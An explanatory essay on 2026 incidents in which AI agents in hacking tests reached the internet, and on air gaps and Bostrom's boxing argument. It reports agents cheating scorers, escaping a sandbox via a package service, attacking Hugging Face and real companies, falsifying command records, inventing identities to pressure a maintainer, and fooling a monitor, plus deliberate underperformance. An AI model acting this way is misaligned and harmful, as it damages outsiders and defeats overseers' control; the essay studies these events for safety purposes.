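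Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. OpenAI wrote two of its tests after it had finished training Astra. In one, a second AI had just refused permission for an action, and Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra could not have learned to pass these particular tests, so the improvement must come from something more general. That could be a stronger tendency to obey restrictions, or a better ability to detect when it is being tested on them.

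## AI systems that got out of tests in 2026

In 2026 several AI systems reached real people's and organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. News reports often presented these cases as a string of escapes, but the systems got onto the internet for different reasons:

- OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier that was supposed to keep them offline.
- Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had no barrier to defeat, because somebody had left a connection open by mistake.
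- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access on purpose, and some of them misused it.

Only the OpenAI case directly tests Bostrom's claim that an AI can break out of isolation. The other cases show how AI systems behave outside isolation, and how easily people can believe a system is isolated when it is not.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI meant most of its test agents to work alone and many to work offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent's commands ran in a separate sandbox in the cloud. Agents without internet access could still install software through a package service, a program on OpenAI's own network that downloaded components from the internet and passed them on. These agents therefore had a filtered connection to the internet and were not air-gapped.

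On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent got the service to contact the open internet on its behalf. By late June, agents had administrator rights over the service. Their activity overloaded it on 4 July, and OpenAI's security team blocked one of their routes, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages, though the people in charge did not know a message board existed. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and a new place to leave messages.

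The tests that resumed that week used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Some exercises were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, which made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

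Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Each agent was a single run of one of a few models, so many were copies of the same model. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack.

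The agents attacked Hugging Face to make their cheating harder to detect. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

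The agents got in using previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and login details they found exposed on the internet. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of research computers there.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

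Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the internal model. They did not examine the earlier events in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own network, so the evidence for those comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the models and its own weak precautions. It found that the models cheated to earn rewards, rarely gave up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI had also run these tests without many of the protections it gives customers. It later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

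### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed.

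All four cases involved exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection on, and neither knew. Anthropic also gave Claude no limits on where to look for the flag.

The models behaved differently once they were online:

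- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, where it reached a database of customer or business records. It recognised that the company was real but continued, usually without questioning whether it had permission.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software component in a public library, and 15 real computers installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that computer to get into the company's database.
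- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

The six runs are about 1 in 23,500 of those Anthropic first searched. In these runs, Claude only had to notice that the connection worked, so this rate doesn't estimate how often it can defeat a barrier.

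In July, Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had reason to believe that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. After learning more, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their task.

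The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model from the middle of an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the exercise, and they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

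The internal research model carried on with its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The reruns made Opus 4.7 look somewhat better, because it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The company then searched a much larger collection of about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

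Google and Meta had similar cases. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during an Irregular exercise that was supposed to be offline. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from public sources in the other two, then stopped when it identified the companies as real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the break-ins caused no damage and that it did not consider them a case of misalignment. Anthropic took much the same view of its own models before it ran its experiments, so Google's conclusion should probably be treated as provisional.

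Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and altered that company's internal systems. Meta attributed this to an error by Irregular that gave the model internet access. A spokesperson for Irregular said that the fault was the one Anthropic had already disclosed and that the case did not involve a "sandbox escape" (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

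### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI gave its test agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* records no attempt by the agents to break out of the virtual machines that separated them from its other systems. They did their damage through their internet access.

AISI ran 122 tests on seven models, in which the model had to break into a simulated network. In ten of the tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 tests (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%).

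The most serious actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

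A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it. He was in a similar position to a gatekeeper, since the agent needed his consent and could use only words to get it, though he was not guarding the AI's box. One refusal is weak evidence about gatekeepers in general. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

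In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond it. This can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction. AISI has not established when the agents understood that their actions were real. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The comparison fits in that the agent was trying to do what AISI had asked, but by means that AISI would never have chosen.

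AISI's case suggests that a box with a deliberate opening is only as safe as the AI's use of that opening, which is the problem Bostrom raised about oracles. The case is not evidence that an AI can break out of a box.

### How long people took to notice

In all of these cases, people could have ended the misbehaviour by stopping the test, as AISI did within about an hour of its first alert. Most testers took much longer to discover the misbehaviour.

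| Case | Unauthorised access began | Testers found out | How they found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | 26 May | 19 July | Security alert |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | January | August or later | Search of old records |
| Anthropic's other three cases | April onwards | 24 July | Search of old records |
| Google's Gemini | May | Late July | Notice from Irregular |
| AISI's agents | 25 July | 28 July | Security alert |

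Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents were responsible, although one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. When the company later ran it on the records, it found that the software would have sent an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

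Nobody was watching these agents closely, so they mostly did not have to hide their intentions to escape notice, the way Bostrom expects an AI to. Many wrote openly about what they were doing.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the OpenAI agents whose records they examined had made those records show one command when they had run another. The examples they saw were all small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But a person who relied on a falsified record would be misled too.

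Close monitoring can also fail if the monitor accepts the AI's reasoning. When Anthropic tested a new AI monitor on the records of its incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 had convinced itself of this and was not trying to deceive a monitor. Anthropic says that its other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch such behaviour reliably.

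There may be more cases than those already known. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported further cases on 16 September in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. A month later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had rated two of the latest cases "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. These cases involved financial, medical and government data.

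### The case for early confirmation

Many people see the incidents as a sign that Bostrom's worry was justified. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* presents the OpenAI case as a demonstration of how hard powerful AI systems can be to contain. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident was "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

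The OpenAI case supports Bostrom's first premise, that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to get out. The agents were trying to pass an exercise, and they found internet access, login details and one another's help useful for that. Nobody had given them the goal of reaching the internet or attacking a company. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This behavior is very close to resource acquisition, one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals. The case is much better evidence than the circuit that turned into a radio, because the agents made plans and wrote down their reasons.

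This only partly supports Bostrom's argument, because most of the agents on the board were stuck on exercises they could not honestly pass. An AI with an achievable task may have much less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the message board. Many of the others may not have found it, but some agents found it and left.

The agents also showed little interest in their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. Survival is another of Bostrom's instrumental goals, but he allows that an agent may accept its own end if it expects others to carry on with its goal. Copies of the same model that share a message board are a very good example of such agents, so this behavior is not strong evidence against him.

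The case fits his third premise well. OpenAI gave its agents a package service because they needed software to do their work, and the agents got out through that service. Without it, the sandbox would have been harder to escape, but the agents would have been less useful.

It also shows how time can help the AI. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox. The sandbox failed, the company repaired it, and agents reached the internet again within days. If OpenAI was confident in the sandbox both times, Bostrom's rough rule for designers who have repeatedly been wrong would give the next version at most a one-in-three chance of being secure.

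The main reason to see the case as early confirmation of Bostrom's argument is that none of these systems was a superintelligence. If agents with ordinary tasks and limited abilities can get out of a sandbox, a far more capable system should get out of it more easily. Wijk and colleagues think the agents succeeded partly because there were many of them, since together they reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even over a long run. A project that ran thousands of copies of a superintelligence would face the same problem, though a project that boxed only one might avoid it.

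The incidents were still much milder than Bostrom's scenario. His AI hides its aims until nobody can stop it, whereas these agents had no known plans beyond passing their exercises. The agent that edited its posts in AISI's test was trying to get a maintainer to approve some code, not to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. The escapes were also reversible. OpenAI's agents sent commands to the outside world from sandboxes that the company could shut down, and Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself anywhere. Much of the attack on Hugging Face subsided when many runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified.

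### The case for faulty test environments

Others think the incidents are better evidence about the boxes than about the AIs. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome in such cases, including the OpenAI case and the three that Anthropic disclosed in July.

This reading is most convincing for the exercises that Irregular ran. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had confirmed that a single issue caused the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as separate ones at OpenAI. Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment shows a problem with managing a supplier, not with the models' abilities, as four companies losing control of four models would have. The four companies' cases should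 therefore not count as four independent confirmations of Bostrom's argument. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been offline as intended.

The open connection explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 disregarded strong evidence that it was attacking real computers, or why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm without changing this tendency, which would matter again the next time somebody made a mistake.

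The engineering explanation fits the OpenAI case less well. The missing monitors and the neglected warning in May were ordinary failures, but the agents got out of the sandbox through unknown flaws, which is the kind of failure Bostrom predicted.

The two readings can be reconciled. An engineer who studies the incident can list the measures that would have stopped it, but that list does not refute Bostrom's cautious claim, which is about what people can know beforehand. OpenAI believed in advance that its sandbox was good enough. The incident also does not show that every box must fail, because OpenAI had built this sandbox partly for convenience.

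The two explanations differ more in their predictions. If basic precautions decide the outcome, developers who isolate their tests properly and monitor them closely should see few serious escapes, even as models improve. If Bostrom's reasoning already applies, more capable models should keep escaping even as isolation improves. The incidents of 2026 can't settle this, because no developer was running its best barriers and its best monitors at the same time. An escape from a simple, well-examined box with working monitors would be much stronger evidence for Bostrom's argument than any of that summer's incidents.

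None of the systems in these cases was behind a true air gap. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. Irregular's exercises had a live connection that nobody had noticed, and AISI had switched its connection on. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later disclosures came amid a review of what its chief executive called "our agents' use of internet access during training and evaluation". An AI on a physically isolated computer could not have used any of these agents' routes out of their tests. It would have needed an overlooked physical channel, such as the radio signals that Bostrom describes, or a person willing to carry something out for it.

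## Disconnecting AI systems from the internet during tests

After AI systems broke into real companies during tests in 2026, hundreds of scientists called on developers to disconnect such systems from the internet, and some testers restricted access on their own initiative. These measures differ in which systems they cover, how fully they isolate them and who decides when the isolation ends.

### What people have proposed and done

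The most prominent proposal comes from an open letter of 13 October 2026. More than 400 scientists signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. They want developers to contain "cyber-capable AI models" in the short term by using "strong sandboxing mechanisms including airgapping (disconnecting from the internet)" (quoted in The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026).

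The request therefore covers only AI that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the signatories addressed it to organisations that develop or test such models. Including development matters because OpenAI's agents first misused its package service during training, so a rule that covered only the final tests before release would have come too late.

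The letter's phrase "including airgapping" could mean that every cyber-capable model needs an air gap, or that an air gap is one of several acceptable methods. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, takes the letter to mean disconnection "by default". The letter also uses "airgapping" to mean disconnecting from the internet, which is a weaker condition. OpenAI's sandboxes were supposedly offline, but they could reach the package service on the company's own network. A company could repeat that arrangement and still call its sandbox disconnected, though it could hardly claim the "high-assurance containment" also requested in the letter.

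It is also unclear what would end the isolation, since "in the short term" sets neither a date nor a test. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, writes that systems should stay disconnected "until they're proven safe", but this phrase is not in the sentence he quotes from the letter. A short-term measure could end once developers have better sandboxes, whereas isolation that has to last until somebody proves a model safe may never end.

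The signatories propose an international body to standardise containment and keep a registry of failures, because they do not want companies to police themselves. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that companies would have to tell the body about every security incident involving a containment failure, and that the reports would eventually become public. Until governments create such a body, compliance depends mostly on the companies. Six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a White House accord on safety a month earlier, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters.

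Anthropic had already suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, not only those that test hacking, as it announced on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Some of these actions occurred while Anthropic's staff were using Claude, and the suspension does not cover that use. The suspension is also voluntary, so Anthropic can lift it.

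The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its agents acted against real people, and promised three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists these as tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluations.

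AISI's pause had a much clearer end than the isolation in the scientists' letter. But the conditions for ending it concerned only the test environment, so meeting them is a reason to expect a safer next test but isn't evidence that any model is safe to release. Testers can also tighten controls while leaving some internet access on.

OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model in August while it worked on its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in the same article wanted shared standards for building and securing test environments. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urges a rapid effort to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet, because the company expects AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months. Better defences would limit the damage an escaped agent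 could do, but they would not prevent the escape.

The most practical advice comes from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. Its *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, covers tests in which an AI can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, and tests in which developers have weakened its safeguards to see everything it can do. The agency warns testers not to rely solely on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI had made a similar mistake when it assumed that models with safety training would leave real people alone. The Directorate also advises testers to use passwords that expire quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. Its publication is guidance, and it does not cover AI agents in everyday use.

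### Bostrom's premises behind an air gap

An air gap doesn't address Bostrom's first premise, that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to get out. It can even add a reason if testers leave a file the task requires out of the sandbox, because getting out then becomes a way to finish the job. OpenAI's agents began by leaving a note about a missing file, and most of those that later used the message board were stuck on exercises they could not honestly solve. Testers who disconnect an AI should therefore supply what the task requires and let the AI report that a task is impossible without being penalized.

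The second premise is that a superintelligence exceeds its keepers at hacking, persuasion and planning. Current systems are not superintelligent, but they are already very good at finding flaws in software and at changing people's opinions by text. An air gap makes hacking much less useful, because even an AI that finds a software flaw has no network connection to send messages over. It has no effect on persuasion if staff read what the AI writes. An air gap therefore works best against an AI whose main strength is hacking, which fairly describes the models that worry the letter's signatories.

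The third premise is that a useful box keeps some channel open. A test needs only a much narrower channel than ordinary work does. For example, the ExploitGym test that OpenAI's agents were taking has 898 exercises, so the full pass/fail results take only 898 bits, or about 112 bytes.

However, testers usually want more than a score. They read the AI's transcripts to learn whether it failed for lack of ability or because an exercise was broken. They may also want to take the attack code it wrote out of the test system to warn the makers of the program it attacked. Someone then has to carry that code to a connected computer, where the air gap gives no protection.

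A true air gap also has to enclose the servers that run the model, so the developer would need separate servers with their own copy of the model. This is expensive, and the developer then has to protect a second copy from theft.

The fourth premise is that, given time, the AI exploits a channel or people open the box. A week-long test gives an AI less time than permanent confinement would, and wiping the computers between runs prevents it from saving its progress. But the people running a test usually intend to open the box afterwards. Bostrom called capability control temporary, and the scientists likewise ask for isolation only in the short term. His argument counts against treating a week without incident in isolation as proof that the system can be trusted with a connection.

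| Risk | Related premise | What an air gap does |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody leaves a connection on by mistake | 3 | Removes the risk, if someone checks the hardware |
| The AI misuses internet access that testers gave it | 3 | Removes the risk |
| The AI breaks out of a software sandbox | 2 and 4 | Reduces the harm, because the AI may control the test computer but can't get online from it |
| Agents pass messages to one another | 3 | Reduces the risk, if testers also separate the test computers |
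| The AI sends radio or other physical signals | 3 | Leaves the risk, though the AI would need a receiver outside |
| The AI persuades a member of staff to help it | 4 | Leaves the risk |
| People carry out harmful code or plans | 3 and 4 | Leaves the risk |
| The AI behaves well only in order to pass | 1 and 4 | Leaves the risk, and may help the AI recognise the test |
| People release a dangerous AI that passed | 4 | Leaves the risk |

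The first two rows account for every major incident of 2026 except OpenAI's, and an air gap would also have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents used. This is a strong case for using an air gap, whether or not one accepts Bostrom's argument. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the incidents on faulty test environments and thinks that years-old security standards could have prevented them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also sees engineering failures rather than an existential risk, and he did not sign the letter. But if human error caused the incidents, an air gap is a sensible remedy because it has fewer settings to get wrong. LeCun and Bostrom would disagree mainly about how long an air gap will remain a sensible remedy.

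An air gap helps only if the system is really disconnected, and testers can be wrong about that. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, and mistakenly believed this. Testers can confirm that a machine has no network card more easily than they can find an error in a long list of software settings. They could also have a program in the sandbox try to contact an outside address before each run, and cancel the run if it succeeds. This check would probably have caught the connection in Anthropic's tests, but it could easily have missed the route through OpenAI's package service, because the program would have had to know how to attack that service.

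### What a test loses without the internet

When an AI completes a task in a test, it shows that it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on its abilities. A failure shows much less, because the AI might succeed with better tools or more information. Isolation therefore weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a disconnected model breaks into a well-defended test network, its developer already has reason to treat it as dangerous, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a manual or a leaked password from the web.

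Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking exercises. If the company tests offline, a model that would solve 60 with internet access but only 45 without it would not get the safeguards it needs. The company could lower the threshold to 35 for offline tests, but it would then restrict some models unnecessarily. It would also need to know how much the internet helps to choose the new threshold. It could measure this on an older model that it already trusts with a connection, although a newer model might make better use of one.

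Testers can make an offline test more realistic by copying parts of the internet into the box. For instance, a human expert could do the exercise online first while a program records every page and tool the expert uses. The copy would contain the pages and tools that one person needed, but an AI might approach the task differently and need others. A copied website also has no owner who might answer an email or notice a break-in.

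An isolated test can overstate ability, too. In AISI's first assessment of Claude Mythos, the model sometimes completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. But the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that the network had no active defenders and raised no alerts. When testers made the environment more complex or divided the network into segments, the model often got stuck and needed more guidance. Completing the 32-step attack is a lower bound on what Mythos could do to an undefended network, but it doesn't show how the model would perform against a company with a good security team.

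The effect of disconnection on tests of a model's tendencies is harder to correct. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests of specific abilities from safety evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm. An agent behind an air gap can't deceive strangers on the internet, so testers learn little from the fact that it never does.

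In an AISI test with live internet access, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people to put pressure on a real software maintainer it had found. If the test had been offline, AISI might not have thought to simulate a maintainer, and might have missed this behaviour. Once testers know about such behaviour, they can look for it in a simulation, and Astra did create false identities in AISI's later simulated tests. Live access is the better way to discover behaviour that nobody has thought of, but the harm falls on strangers who never agreed to take part.

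A missing connection may also help a model recognise that it is being tested, although an unrealistic task is probably a stronger clue.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that a claim about how a system will perform in use should be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. For example, a developer's claim that a model will not harm outsiders once it is online needs evidence about how the model treats outsiders. If the developer has only tested how well the model attacks an isolated network, more of those tests would not strengthen the claim.

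### One hacking test, run three ways

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a company's network and steal a file of customer records, and whether it leaves everyone else alone. They build a fictional company with twenty computers and run the test 200 times under each of three conditions. The results below are invented.

In the fully offline test, the model gets the twenty computers, the usual hacking tools and a collection of manuals. It steals the file in 40 of 200 runs. The testers now know that with these materials it succeeds against this network about 20% of the time. They can also see whether it attacks anything in the box that they told it to leave alone, such as the computer that keeps the score. They can't see whether, with internet access, it would have searched for the employees' real passwords or taken over a stranger's server to launch its attack. They also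 don't know how many of the 160 failed runs would have succeeded if the model could have searched the web.

The testers add a simulated internet, with an imitation search engine, a software library and a public forum where another AI plays the users. The model now succeeds in 60 runs, so the extra information probably helps. In 10 runs it also attacks one of the imitation outsiders. If it first wrote that the outsider was obviously fake, the testers can't be sure it would attack a real one, but they have good reason not to connect it to the internet yet. If it had attacked nobody in 200 runs, they could be 95% confident that it attacks in less than about 1.5% of runs in this simulation, though the rate on the real internet could be higher.

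The AI that simulates the forum's users also has to run inside the isolated area. If it runs on the developer's ordinary servers, the simulation needs a network connection, and a capable agent might escape through that connection.

**With live access** to the internet, the model succeeds in 70 of the 200 runs. This is the best estimate of what it could do for a criminal with the same tools, though it is imperfect because websites change from month to month and the model may find a published solution to the exercise. Any attack on an outsider would also be real. If the model took unauthorised actions as often as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests, about 42 of the 200 runs would include one, which would be very hard to justify for a slightly better estimate.

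The testers could reduce the danger by running the offline test first. If the model did well enough to need the strictest safeguards, they could stop there, because a live test would not change the decision. If it did badly, they could move on to the simulation, and then perhaps to limited live access with close monitoring.

Testing models offline first has a weakness that one would expect from Bostrom's argument. Models get live access if they look weak or harmless offline, so a deceptive model seeking a connection would have a reason to fail on purpose. Astra could do this undetected when testers asked it to, though there is no evidence that it does so unasked. Still, testers should not connect a model on the basis of a low score if they have other reasons to think it is more capable.

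### Who should stay offline, and who should decide

One position is that isolation should be the default for any model with serious hacking skills. Security experts told Alspach (2026), for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for the most capable of these models, since OpenAI's agents had got past them. Isolation by default also guards against oversights like the one that left several models online in Irregular's tests, because a model stays offline unless testers deliberately connect it.

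Other proposals would isolate an AI system only as much as its danger requires. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, modeled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its safety levels for biological laboratories. Testers could then let a weak model browse the web and keep a strong one behind an air gap, which would save them the trouble of isolating every model.

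Testers have to choose the safeguards for the first test before they have its result. The safest solution is to start every new model with the strongest safeguards it might plausibly need and relax them later. The safeguards an AI system needs could also change without anyone retraining the model. OpenAI's agents achieved together what one of them probably could not have done alone, so safeguards that are strong enough for one copy may be too weak for a thousand.

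A third option is to leave the connection on and watch closely. This keeps the test realistic, but the monitor has to notice trouble and act quickly. Mythos 5's booby-trapped software component was on real computers within about an hour. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Testers often use one AI to check another's actions and written reasoning, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that companies quickly locked systems down after the incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

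In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic distinguishes a hard boundary, which limits what an agent can reach, from training and instructions, which affect only what it tends to do. Anthropic adds that a tight boundary allows people to relax their oversight. That may be reasonable for an agent doing routine programming, but it would be a mistake in a test of a dangerous model. Testers isolate such a model partly to study what it tries to do, and they learn nothing from an attempt that nobody sees, so they need a monitor as well as an air gap.

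The remaining dispute is about who decides whether to reconnect a system. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong commercial reason to conclude that the model is ready. The scientists' letter therefore calls for independent oversight. The American framework would place examiners inside AI companies, much as the government already oversees large banks. According to Riehl, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release. Thallam more modestly suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents, which would help outsiders learn from a bad decision but would not prevent it.

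Existing institutions have limited powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) can't legally compel a company to share a model. The Trump administration had stopped American companies from giving AISI early access to their models, and lifted that block only two days before the scientists published their letter. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers, though it hopes to help establish practices that could later become formal standards. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, finds deep flaws in both the structures that regulate AI and the companies' own security. But Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

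Independent examiners would help with half of the problem in Bostrom's sandbox story, because their careers and profits would not depend on the release. But they would see the same test results as the company, and a deceptive AI that could fool the company's researchers could probably fool them too.

### When a system outgrows its box

Bostrom's pessimism about boxing a superintelligence does not count against isolating weaker systems. His second premise is false for an AI that is good at hacking but no better than its keepers at most other things. He also recommends limiting an AI's powers while its developers are still working on its goals. The agents that got out in 2026 did so over networks, and nothing they did suggests that they could have crossed a real air gap without human help.

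The usual reply is that nobody may know when a system has outgrown its box. Testers estimate its abilities from how it performs inside the box, but a failure there proves little, and the AI may have a reason to fail. AI abilities may also jump from one model to the next, or grow when people run more copies of a model. Ordinary sandboxes may already be too weak. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape. The Center for AI Safety predicts in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that robust containment will probably take years to develop, while AI's abilities advance much faster.

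Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to depend on an air gap, but it doesn't justify testing without one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new system could cross an air gap and would do so to attack outsiders, and a further 19% chance that it couldn't cross one but would attack if it had an internet connection. Testing it online then carries a 24% risk of an attack, while testing it behind an air gap carries a 5% risk. The air gap is safer even when testers don't know whether the system could cross it.

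The comparison changes if the developers would never have run the system online. They are then choosing between a 5% risk and no risk, and the air gap has made them willing to take a chance they would otherwise have refused. Bostrom thought a project could avoid this false sense of security by treating its box as an extra precaution. That is easy if the system would be fairly safe without the box, but much harder if the box is the only reason anyone agreed to switch the system on.

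Isolation would also change which accidents people see. In the example, the air gap stops attacks by the weaker systems but not by the one most able to do harm. Developers might go years without an incident and grow more confident, even though their record would come almost entirely from systems that could not have crossed the gap. Bostrom's story of the sandbox begins with a similar run of success. A registry like the one the scientists propose would be more useful if it also included failed escape attempts, since these might show that systems were getting closer to escaping.

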